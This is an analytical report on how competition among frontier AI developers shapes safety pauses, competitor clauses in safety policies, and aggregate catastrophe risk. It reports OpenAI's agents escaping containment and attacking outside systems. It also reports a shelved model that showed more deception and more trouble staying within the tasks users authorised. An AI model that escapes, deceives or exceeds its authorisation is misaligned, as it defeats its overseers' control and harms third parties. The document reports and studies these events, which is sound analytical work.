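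So many insiders are probably right that their employers feel the pressure. But the statement is general, and signers did not have to name a test their employer had dropped or a date it had moved. The statement also supported a request for government action, which would be less urgent if companies could restrain themselves. Altman's involvement makes it less independent as evidence of how OpenAI behaves.

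Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and resigned in September. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward AI that improves itself and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but believed that Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon's account is stronger evidence than a signature because resigning means giving up a job, but it too was about the companies' general direction.

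OpenAI paused some of its work and published unusual detail about the pauses. Right after the July incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

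OpenAI estimated that the ongoing monitoring required by its new safeguards used computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models consumed. If monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. OpenAI gave up this time and computing power while racing other developers, which rules out the most extreme version of the race argument, that no company can ever wait.

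Even when a company pauses, competition may have shortened the pause. Without rivals, the company might have paused for two months instead of two weeks, but the public record shows only the pause that happened.

In September, the agents escaped again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security improvements made after the first incident had proved insufficient and that OpenAI had paused training again. Between the two pauses, the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, and days later it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved a famous mathematical conjecture. The pauses evidently interrupted only some kinds of work.

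Along with safety concerns, a shortage of computing power was slowing OpenAI that month. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) described a staff meeting at which Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company short of computing power loses less by slowing down, and would gain more than usual if its rivals slowed down too.

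On September 28, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal described more deception than before and more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

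This is about the best public example of a developer missing a planned release because of its own safety tests, since the company had set a date and explained why it missed it. It also shows how far internal tests can restrain a company that still has rivals. But poor alignment can make a product harder to sell as well as dangerous, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to dangers its customers would never notice, such as a model helping to attack somebody else's computers.

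### Whether OpenAI's accident changed Anthropic

Amodei has said that events at OpenAI affected what Anthropic did. In a September essay, he wrote that he had become convinced the industry had to slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened at its own company. He also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the kind of access employees have and who check whether a company keeps its safety promises. By November, he had reported that they had begun work.

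Anthropic's change in practice can be dated, and Amodei attributed it to OpenAI's accident, but he made the decision himself and wanted others to copy it, which weakens his account as evidence. Anthropic was influenced by a rival's accident rather than a rival's restraint, much as a company in Choi and colleagues' model learns from a competitor's product whether its own is safe. Amodei also pointed to similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, so he might have reached the same conclusion without OpenAI's accident.

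Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the response to Amodei's essay a rare moment of agreement between competing AI companies. The companies mostly agreed on what the whole industry should do. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for all developers. Anthropic's commitment may have helped get those steps included, but the accord is voluntary and does not require competitors to accept evaluators.

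### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's answer

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model from November to January. This was its largest act of restraint so far. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress. The company wanted the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision.

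Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would give up almost half its lead. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, programs that detect attempts at misuse, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others.

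The most novel measure was a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. This is meant to prevent a loop in which each model starts building its successor as soon as it is ready. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "I really hope Google crushes them", Anthropic may still use the new model for safety research during the wait. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic's shorter wait is roughly what one would expect from a company that fears losing ground by acting alone.

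The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited AI that improves itself for a leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic had most likely already decided to slow down by then, rather than reacting to a rival's advance, because pre-training was due to begin that month and a company doesn't reassign 100 people in a day.

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay, "mere hours" later according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to prove it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

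OpenAI favors defining such limits by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published OpenAI's figures on November 22. On a logarithmic scale, they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for later models. Companies could agree, for instance, not to train a model below a certain score until monitoring had reached a set standard. They would all have to use the same text, because the score depends on the text being predicted. A common measure would help with the visibility problem in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because a company could check whether its rival had stopped where it promised to.

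Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. As an example of restraint, they cited OpenAI's own pause in September, which they said came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic had delayed its own schedule, and OpenAI responded with a proposal for the whole industry.

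The proposal was also probably not a response to the delay. On November 18, OpenAI had published a description of its safety checks from training to release, and four days later Pachocki had suggested both perplexity and shared limits. The main ideas were therefore public more than a week before Anthropic's announcement. Amodei's essay may have influenced the timing or wording of OpenAI's statement, but OpenAI could also have chosen November 30 simply because it was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT.

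OpenAI may even have influenced Anthropic. InfoQ reports that a footnote in Anthropic's essay acknowledged that OpenAI had begun assessing the risks of internal training and deployment in the summer. Amodei now wants a law requiring every frontier developer to do such assessments. If Anthropic took the practice from OpenAI, this would be a small example of the Race to the Top with OpenAI leading instead of Anthropic. But both companies had seen agents misbehave inside a developer's own systems that year, so each had reason to adopt the practice independently.

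By the end of November, the two companies' public positions had moved much closer together than their actions. A joint institution could bring their actions closer too. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. If one of them stops at a limit set by that body that it would otherwise have passed, there will be much better evidence that companies can restrain each other.

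### Antitrust law and China

Antitrust law is an obstacle for American companies that want to slow down together. It forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or get less. In September, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support. OpenAI's representatives told reporters that the company had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development.

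On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing down, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had argued that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

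The dispute and the search for a race effect both depend on whether one company's decision caused another's. The law punishes agreements, and companies that reach the same decision separately haven't broken it. The subscribers therefore have to show that one company's restraint depended on another's, as would a researcher trying to prove that restraint spreads. This gives the companies a reason to attribute every pause to their own tests or accidents, as OpenAI did in August and Anthropic in November. Those explanations may well be true. But a company that had slowed down because a rival did would now be foolish to say so in writing, so the absence of such statements is weaker evidence against restraint spreading than it would otherwise be.

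The legal risk may also prevent the most effective kind of restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms often stop only if each trusts the other to stop. If companies can't legally assure each other that they will stop, they have to infer each other's intentions from press releases. Whatever its legal merits, the lawsuit therefore pushes companies toward separate, smaller pauses like Anthropic's.

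The other standard argument against slowing down is about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". Axios reported the same fear among American companies and policymakers, who see Chinese open-weight models closing the gap. In this argument, China is the rival that never stops in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

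The argument that slowing down would let Chinese developers catch up depends on how large the lead is and on whether anything else can slow them. A six-week delay would use up little of a one-year lead but most of a two-month lead. Amodei accepts part of the argument. He rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, but he thinks strict export controls on advanced chips can preserve enough of a lead to allow a slower pace. Mowshowitz, a commentator who often finds Anthropic too optimistic, agrees with him on this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

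Bessent's remark is evidence of a race effect because a senior official plainly gave a competitor's expected behavior as a reason not to pause. It explains the administration's reluctance to impose limits. But no American developer has publicly blamed a specific Chinese model for a specific shortened test, and any company or government that opposed regulation for other reasons could use the same argument.

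### What companies gain by asking for a slowdown

Critics doubt that the calls for restraint are sincere. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, analysts and former government evaluators suggested that the companies wanted to win public favor before the midterm elections, attract investors before listing their shares, and set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of human extinction distracted from present harms, such as the use of AI in war.

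An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed to the pause in training and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Both replies are somewhat persuasive, but neither rules out the motives the critics describe.

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, made a more specific charge about Anthropic's model legislation, which would count any AI model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations as a frontier model. Sacks puts today's leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times as many, so the rules would also reach much smaller companies. According to InfoQ, he added that the count includes later training, which could bring in a business that only adapts a large open-weight model. Amodei maintains that Anthropic's proposals fall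 entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. If Sacks's reading of the draft is right, the threshold is too low for that aim, but this wouldn't be evidence that Anthropic's own delay was a pretense.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, noted that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, while its leaders called for independent checks. A company's lobbying is often a better guide to which limits it would accept than its executives' writing.

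Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped after the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic's shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, but the rise weakens the claim that the delay was a sacrifice. Investors may have expected customers to value the caution, or hoped for rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors too. If careful companies can expect such rewards, rivals have a commercial reason to copy them, and the Race to the Top doesn't depend on companies being unselfish.

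Mowshowitz objects that even if Anthropic is entirely sincere, staying at the front to have influence gives its rivals a reason to build more powerful AI faster, as well as an example of good safety practice. Which effect is larger depends on how good the practices are, and Mowshowitz considers them badly inadequate for the systems the companies are trying to build. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger from the public record. They can see embedded evaluators and waiting periods, but they don't know how much sooner OpenAI or Google trained a model because Anthropic was ahead.

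### How strong the evidence is in each direction

The evidence that rivals' advances change developers' priorities and release dates is fairly strong, mainly because of the code red. The evidence that they change safety practices is much weaker. Several people with inside knowledge said that competition had cut testing at OpenAI from months to days, and it probably did contribute, but no public case links a particular release by one company to a specific test or safeguard that another gave up.

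The evidence that developers imitate each other's restraint is even weaker, and there is no good public evidence yet that one slowed down because another had. Developers have delayed training and withheld models at some disadvantage to themselves, but each time the company had its own reasons. Amodei's response to OpenAI's accident is the best example of one company's experience changing another's practice, but he was responding to bad news rather than to a rival's restraint.

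Much of this uncertainty comes from what companies choose to publish. If each developer published how many days of testing it had planned for a model before a rival's release, and how many it carried out, outsiders could at least see whether developers shorten testing after a competitor's launch.

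## Safety policies that let a company loosen safeguards when a competitor does

Several developers have written policies that would let them weaken their safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI, a nonprofit research center in London, found thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to the risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

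### How a competitor clause works

Suppose Companies A and B each have a model that crosses a capability threshold for hacking, and A releases its model with filters that stop fewer harmful requests than B's do. Under a typical competitor clause, B's staff first check that A's model is that capable and that its safeguards are weaker. They then judge whether relaxing B's filters would noticeably increase the total danger to the public. If they decide it wouldn't, B may relax them, on the reasoning that anyone who wants to break into a hospital's network can already use A's model.

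That last judgment is an assessment of marginal risk with a competitor's model as the baseline. B could instead compare its model with what people can do unaided, with the models available in some past year, or with its own previous model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains the clause that most closely matches this kind of policy. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires against the same kind of danger. It must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

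The other companies bring rivals in at different points.

| Company and date of policy | What it looks at | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether a rival has an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether public models with weaker security are about as capable | Google DeepMind may adjust the security it recommends against theft |
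| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe would happen without this particular model | If it would, the model doesn't count as critical |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether Anthropic leads, or its rivals have strong protections | Anthropic promises to delay until its own protections are good enough |

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September but still wrote that some protections benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers apply them. Meta considers competitors' models earlier, when it decides how dangerous its own model is. Read literally, its definition of the critical category means that a competitor's release could move a Meta model out of that category without any change to the model. Williams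 and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. They compared the policies in October 2025, and both companies may have changed their wording since.

Amazon asks whether a model gives attackers material help beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Those tools might include other companies' models, though Amazon doesn't say so.

Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, using public evidence about their safeguards. The framework doesn't apply the competitor clause's conditions to this step. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards for a new model from the start, without making an adjustment that OpenAI would have to announce.

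### How Anthropic's policy changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency". One example was a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

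Version 2.0, in October 2024, greatly broadened the exception. It now applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The developer no longer had to be a bad actor, nor catastrophe imminent. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because the extra risk from its models would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate, rather than consult the government beforehand.

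Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this clause and still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

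Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The wording discussed here is from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2.

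The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it will not weaken its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include classifiers, limits on access and security against theft. It also says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months and set public goals for improving its safety work, although it describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

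Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter than its own plans, and it says it can't promise to follow them alone. For AI that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends protections that would hold against well-funded teams. It says this would probably require security at roughly level 4 on a scale by RAND, a research organization. Anthropic's own plan for such AI is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of requests and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats.

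Anthropic's actions beyond its own plan depend partly on its competitors. Two of the three promises in the appendix concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that probably comes from automated research.

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
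- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument for their own models, it will match or exceed their overall protection. It will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

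Until 2026, Anthropic's policy started from strict safeguards that the company could loosen if a rival was careless, but it now starts from a lower level of safeguards that the company can raise if a rival is careful.

The first promise matches a result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. The second does not apply if even one competitor near the frontier lacks a strong safety case. If a careless rival is about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies.

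Some controls remain in that case. If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because others pose the same danger, its Risk Report must compare its models and protections with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to encourage regulation. When the argument about competitors plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. The older clause required neither approval. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Its delay of pre-training in November 2026 makes that statement easier to believe.

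Missing information about rivals has opposite effects under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it loosens anything, so if it can't find out, its safeguards stay as they are. Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or clear evidence that they are behind, so without that evidence it can go ahead. Companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models, so this could be the most important difference in the policies' wording. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information and will have to use its judgment.

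Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, says that the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Anthropic loosened its policy most by rewriting it, not by using the competitor clause. A company can rewrite any voluntary framework it adopts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose the changes, and the board must approve them.

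### Whether OpenAI's clause still stands

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, didn't mention competitors' safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the new clause in the month it appeared.

The clause appears to still be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties, is meant to operate alongside it. In August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach and would revise the Preparedness Framework. But when it announced on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it applied the existing version and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, described a framework for the company's newer training practices as still in preparation.

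In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level before any update. The competitor clause covers Critical systems as well as High ones, so OpenAI could use it to relax safeguards on its most dangerous models if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

### Why a company might match a less careful rival

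Both companies argue that a developer can't control the total risk alone. OpenAI says that a rival's unprotected release could raise the danger to the public and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that danger. An expensive filter on B's model may then protect nobody, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable, but add that companies may also fear a competitive disadvantage, although none of the frameworks gives that reason.

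Anthropic's 2026 argument is mainly about pausing. If one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument justifies continued development better than it justifies weaker filters, because keeping a good filter on a finished model usually sets a company back much less than stopping training does.

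Making promises conditional also has a strategic purpose, because a company that will be careful whatever happens gives its rivals no extra reason to be careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can sometimes keep to a slower pace because each would speed up if the other did. Anthropic similarly hopes that commitments like its own will help prevent an inadvertent race to the bottom if developers can show each other that they are taking care. This works only if rivals can see that a company is being careful, and OpenAI's duty to announce any change helps with that.

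Other industries use marginal risk differently. European transport regulators apply a principle called GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the best existing practice. That baseline tends to become safer over time, whereas the baseline in a competitor clause can become more dangerous because it is set by a rival with weak protections. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

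The closest precedent found for a clause that lets a company loosen safeguards when a competitor does comes from research on viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little danger. But governments strictly oversee those laboratories, while an AI company applying its own clause mostly oversees itself.

### What a company would have to verify

To use a clause properly, a company has to get three judgments right. The frameworks don't explain how it would do so.

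Before loosening its safeguards, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold. Developers struggle to do this even with their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still working out whether the model needed them. A company has much less access to a competitor's model and may have to rely on press releases and published test scores, which can exaggerate what the model can do. If the company overestimates the rival's model, it may relax its own filters in response to a danger that doesn't exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, which could make such mistakes less common.

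The company must then establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Company A might keep some protections secret so that attackers can't study them, and company B can't discover all of them by using A's model. Two companies can also reach equal protection by different methods. For example, one might remove dangerous material from its training data while the other blocks dangerous answers. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably compare safeguards when they lack rigorous ways to measure their own.

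Finally, it has to judge that loosening its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk, which requires deciding how much is meaningful. Even if each of the three judgments were right nine times in ten and the errors were unrelated, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. Real errors are likely to be biased in the same direction, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to think well of its own safeguards and badly of its competitor's, and market pressure strengthens that reason.

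### When a second weak model adds danger

According to Williams and colleagues, even when the two models are equally capable, the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same after B relaxes its filters only if three conditions hold.

The first is that attackers know about A's weakly protected model. Many may not, especially if A has published little about the model's dangerous abilities. They may try B's model because it is better known. OpenAI's promise to announce any loosening could make this worse, because attackers would learn from the announcement that two companies' models had become easier to misuse.

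Attackers must also be able to switch to A's model easily. They usually can, but running an open-weight model may take hardware and skills that a user of B's website doesn't have. Someone already using B's model may never bother to switch.

The third condition is that attackers gain nothing from having both models. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, since A's model might be better at finding a flaw in the hospital's software and B's might be better at writing the program that exploits it. They cite 2024 work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on how attackers can combine models that are safe on their own.

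Accidents are different because the victims don't choose the weakest model. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously bad medical advice to one user in a million each year with good safeguards, and to ten in a million with poor ones. A has 100 million users and poor safeguards, and B has 50 million different users and good ones. Together they harm 1,050 people a year. If B loosens its safeguards to match A's, the figure rises to 1,500. The additional 450 people are all B's users, whom A's safeguards don't affect, so B can't cite A's poor safeguards as a reason why loosening its own would be harmless.

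The case for loosening safeguards to match a rival is weakest for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. If each weakly protected model has an independent 1 percent chance of causing such an event, a second model nearly doubles the total chance, to 1.99 percent. Escaped models might also exchange code or strengthen each other's harmful behavior, which would raise the combined risk further.

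OpenAI's clause applies the same conditions to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, although a rival's carelessness is a much better excuse for loosening safeguards against weapons and hacking than for loosening them on a model that might escape while improving itself.

Loosening safeguards because a rival did may carry legal risks too. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Some courts would hold every mine owner liable, even though each could say that the worker would have become ill anyway. A company that removed a safeguard it had installed would also find it hard to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

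### A fall from 99 to 91 percent

Suppose company B's filters stop 99 percent of harmful attempts and company A's stop 90 percent. B cites A's weaker filters and lets its own fall to 91 percent. Out of every 10,000 harmful attempts on B's model, 900 now get through instead of 100, which is nine times as many. B is still more protective than A, as OpenAI's clause requires.

Whether the clause's other conditions forbid the change depends mostly on what attackers do. The table shows how many of 10,000 attackers would succeed under three invented assumptions.

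| What the attackers do | B stops 99% | B stops 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Half use only A's model and half use only B's | 550 | 950 |
| All try both models, and the filters fail independently | 1,090 | 1,810 |
| All try both models, and whatever gets past B's filters would get past A's | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The number of successful attackers rises by 73 percent in the first case and by 66 percent in the second. It would be hard to call either increase insignificant, so an honest assessor who accepted either assumption would have to reject the change. In the third case, everyone B's stronger filter stops would succeed with A's model anyway, so the assessor could approve the change.

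B would struggle to find out which case it was in, because it can't see what people do after its filters block them. OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase, and its own staff would judge whether one had occurred. But it would have to confirm the facts and announce the change, so outsiders could at least challenge the result. Anthropic's current policy seems to rule out the same cut for chemical and biological weapons if it started from the 99 percent standard, because it plans to keep those protections at least as strong whatever its rivals do. Its 2024 clause would have required only that the added risk be small, not that Anthropic stay ahead of the other developer.

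The requirement to remain more protective stops two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, since A, at 90 percent, couldn't cite B as a reason to go lower. But it lets B's safeguards fall whenever A's do. If A let its filters fall to 80 percent for reasons of its own, B could consider lowering its own to 81. Williams and colleagues warn that one careless company could cause many others to lower their protections quickly. Meta might start this unintentionally, because it weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. A competitor that compared itself with Meta might then lower its own safeguards without considering those benefits.

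### Ten small increases and a fixed baseline

The total can also rise slowly. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 1 percent a year and that companies loosen their safeguards ten times in succession. Each change raises the risk by a tenth of its current level, and each company judges its own change to be small. The risk after ten changes is

1% × 1.1<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.6%.

The last increase is the largest, at about 0.24 percentage points, so nobody approved anything close to the full rise of 1.6 points. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has warned of "risk creep". In this calculation, the risk rises even if every company is honest and makes no mistake in its assessment.

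One remedy is to measure the risk from every model against the level on the same past date. Williams and colleagues cite 2025 work by Alaga and Chen and by the Frontier Model Forum on such baselines, for example the models available in 2023. If companies may raise the risk by no more than 10 percent above that baseline, the first change in the example is allowed, but the second is not, because it would bring the total increase to 21 percent.

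Anthropic already uses a fixed baseline for part of its policy. To decide whether a model could replace the experts needed to design new biological weapons, it suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release can't make Anthropic's model look less capable. But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, it may consider the risks that other developers' models pose now. It promises to acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms even if it adds little to the total risk, so readers of its Risk Reports should be able to see both judgments.

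A fixed 2023 baseline may blame B for harm that B can no longer prevent, such as harm that people could do anyway with open-weight models they have already downloaded. The longer the baseline stays in place, the more often this will happen, and companies will ask to move it. A regulator could adjust the baseline for irreversible dangers but not for a competitor's weak filters, which the competitor could still fix.

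Measuring added risk against a fixed date also fails to solve the problem if each company gets its own allowance. If ten companies each added 10 percent of the 2023 risk, the total would double even though none had exceeded its limit. The allowance has to cover the whole industry, so somebody has to keep track of the total.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with protections against theft separately from safety measures such as filters. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues read its sixth commitment, on security, as allowing a company to take open models into account. This makes sense because a criminal gains little by stealing a model when an equally good one is free to download. They found it unclear whether the code or the EU's AI Act allows similar comparisons with competitors for safety measures, such as weakening a filter because a rival's is weaker.

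## When the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks

To find out whether competition has added to the total, an analyst needs to know what the total would otherwise have been. Let p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>n</sub> be the standalone risks of n developers, each the chance that a developer would cause a catastrophe in a stated period if it had no rivals. Let P be the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the same period when all of them compete. Aggregate risk is superadditive when

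P > p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>.

Nobody has measured these quantities for real developers, so all the AI risk figures below are either invented or taken from theoretical models. They illustrate how the test works and are not estimates of actual risk.

### How much racing it takes

Suppose Companies A and B each have a standalone risk of 1 percent, and competition changes neither. If their accidents are independent, the chance that both avoid a catastrophe is 0.99², so the aggregate risk is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. This is less than 2 percent because the sum double-counts the 0.01 percent chance that both companies cause a catastrophe. Without a race effect, independent risks always combine to less than their sum.

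If racing raises each company's risk to 1.5 percent, the combined risk becomes 1 − 0.985², or 2.98 percent. That is almost one percentage point more than the sum of the standalone risks.

The break-even point follows from the same formula. Let p be each company's standalone risk and q its risk while racing. The total, 1 − (1 − q)², exceeds 2p when (1 − q)² is less than 1 − 2p, which means that

q > 1 − √(1 − 2p).

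| Standalone risk of each company | Racing risk that each must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005% |
| 5% | 5.13% |
| 10% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 55.3% |

If two developers each have a small standalone risk p, competition has to raise each one's risk by only about p²/2 for the combined risk to exceed the sum of the standalone risks, so almost any race effect is enough. Larger standalone risks require a much larger increase. When each standalone risk is 50 percent, the sum is already 100 percent, so the combined risk cannot exceed it.

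Shared flaws also make a superadditive total harder to reach. If A's and B's models always fail together and each company has a racing risk of 1.5 percent, the total risk is also 1.5 percent. Racing would then have to more than double each company's risk to make the total superadditive. No matter how the failures overlap, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the companies' actual risks. So if every catastrophe comes from a single company's model, a superadditive total means that at least one company is more dangerous than it would be alone.

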